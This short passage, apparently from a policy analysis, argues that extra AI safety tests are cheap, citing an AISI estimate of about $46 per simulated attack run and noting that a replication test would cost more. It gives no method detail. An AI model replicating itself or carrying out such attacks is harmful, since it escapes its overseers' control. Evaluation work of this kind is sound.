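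The extra tests would not have to be very expensive. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 per run with GLM-5.2, so ten runs would cost less than $500. A replication test would cost more to design, and more to run with a model the size of K3.1 Pro, but a developer could reuse the design for every later release.
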